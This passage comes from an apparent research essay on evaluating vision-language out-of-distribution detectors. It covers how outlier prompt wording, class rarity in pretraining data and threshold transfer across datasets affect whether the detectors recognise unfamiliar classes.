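The published experiments with templates and paraphrases show that wording matters, but they don't include this comparison. Lee and colleagues also varied the length of the outlier prompts. Results on iNaturalist were best with prompts of moderate length, while results on textures could get worse as the prompts grew longer. Longer prompts may also differ in meaning, so we can't attribute these differences in results to wording alone.

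### Rare, common and new classes

Testing the effect of familiarity requires knowing how often each outlier class appears in the pretraining data. That excludes OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is not public, but some OpenCLIP models were trained on public collections of images and captions. For these models, a researcher can count the captions that mention each class, sort the classes into rare and common ones, and add a group of things that first appeared after the data was collected.

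Rare classes are often specialised, such as a particular kind of beetle, and are hard for anyone to tell from their relatives. Each rare class should therefore be matched with a common class that is about equally close to the known classes. Comparing the two groups' meaning gaps is also better than comparing their AUROCs, which can differ for reasons unrelated to the names.

If recognition depends on exposure, the gap should shrink as the classes become rarer and nearly vanish for a new product with a made-up name. If the detector still flags that product, deleting related words from the list would help show whether it relied on them. A rate measured on 50 images has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, so a test of new classes would need a fairly large set of images.

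The earlier work on concept frequency and the comparison in *In or Out?* give reason to expect an effect but don't show how large it would be for outlier prompts.

### Carrying the threshold over

The last test simulates deployment, where a detector's settings must be chosen before the real outliers arrive. The researcher uses one outlier set to choose the threshold, the template and the length of the word list, then applies the detector unchanged to a different set. The researcher should report the share of outliers accepted and the share of known images rejected, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold and so can't show whether the chosen one works on the new set.

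Standard benchmarks already do part of this, since they set the FPR95 threshold using only the known images. With the same WordNet list, the eight models that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested rejected nearly all the plant photographs but accepted most of the outliers in Fi-ImageNet-1k.

A word list can fail to carry over to a new dataset even when the models can recognize its outliers. With the WordNet list, the models accepted 66.4% of outliers on Textures and 25.7% on 360OpenSet. With the outliers' true names, they accepted 7.5% and 4.9%, so most of the difference between the datasets came from the list.

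### What a pass would mean

Passing these tests would show that a model's scores depend on what the outlier names mean, but not that the model understands them in a richer sense. A model can connect "tayra" with photographs of a long, dark animal without representing what a tayra eats or where it lives.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that construct validity is not a single yes-or-no property, and that a benchmark's response to a meaningful change can be informative even when the benchmark measures a broad ability poorly. The meaning gap is useful in this limited way. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that even a well-supported claim about an ability doesn't tell a user how a system will perform in practice. A wildlife survey would still have to test the detector on its own cameras and animals.

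The answer can also differ between classes. On equal numbers of vehicle and sparrow images, a model that names 90% of the vehicles and 10% of the sparrows has the same average as one that names half of each. Even when given the true names, CLIP does far better on food than on birds, so the researcher should report the naming accuracy and the meaning gap for each group of classes as well as the averages.
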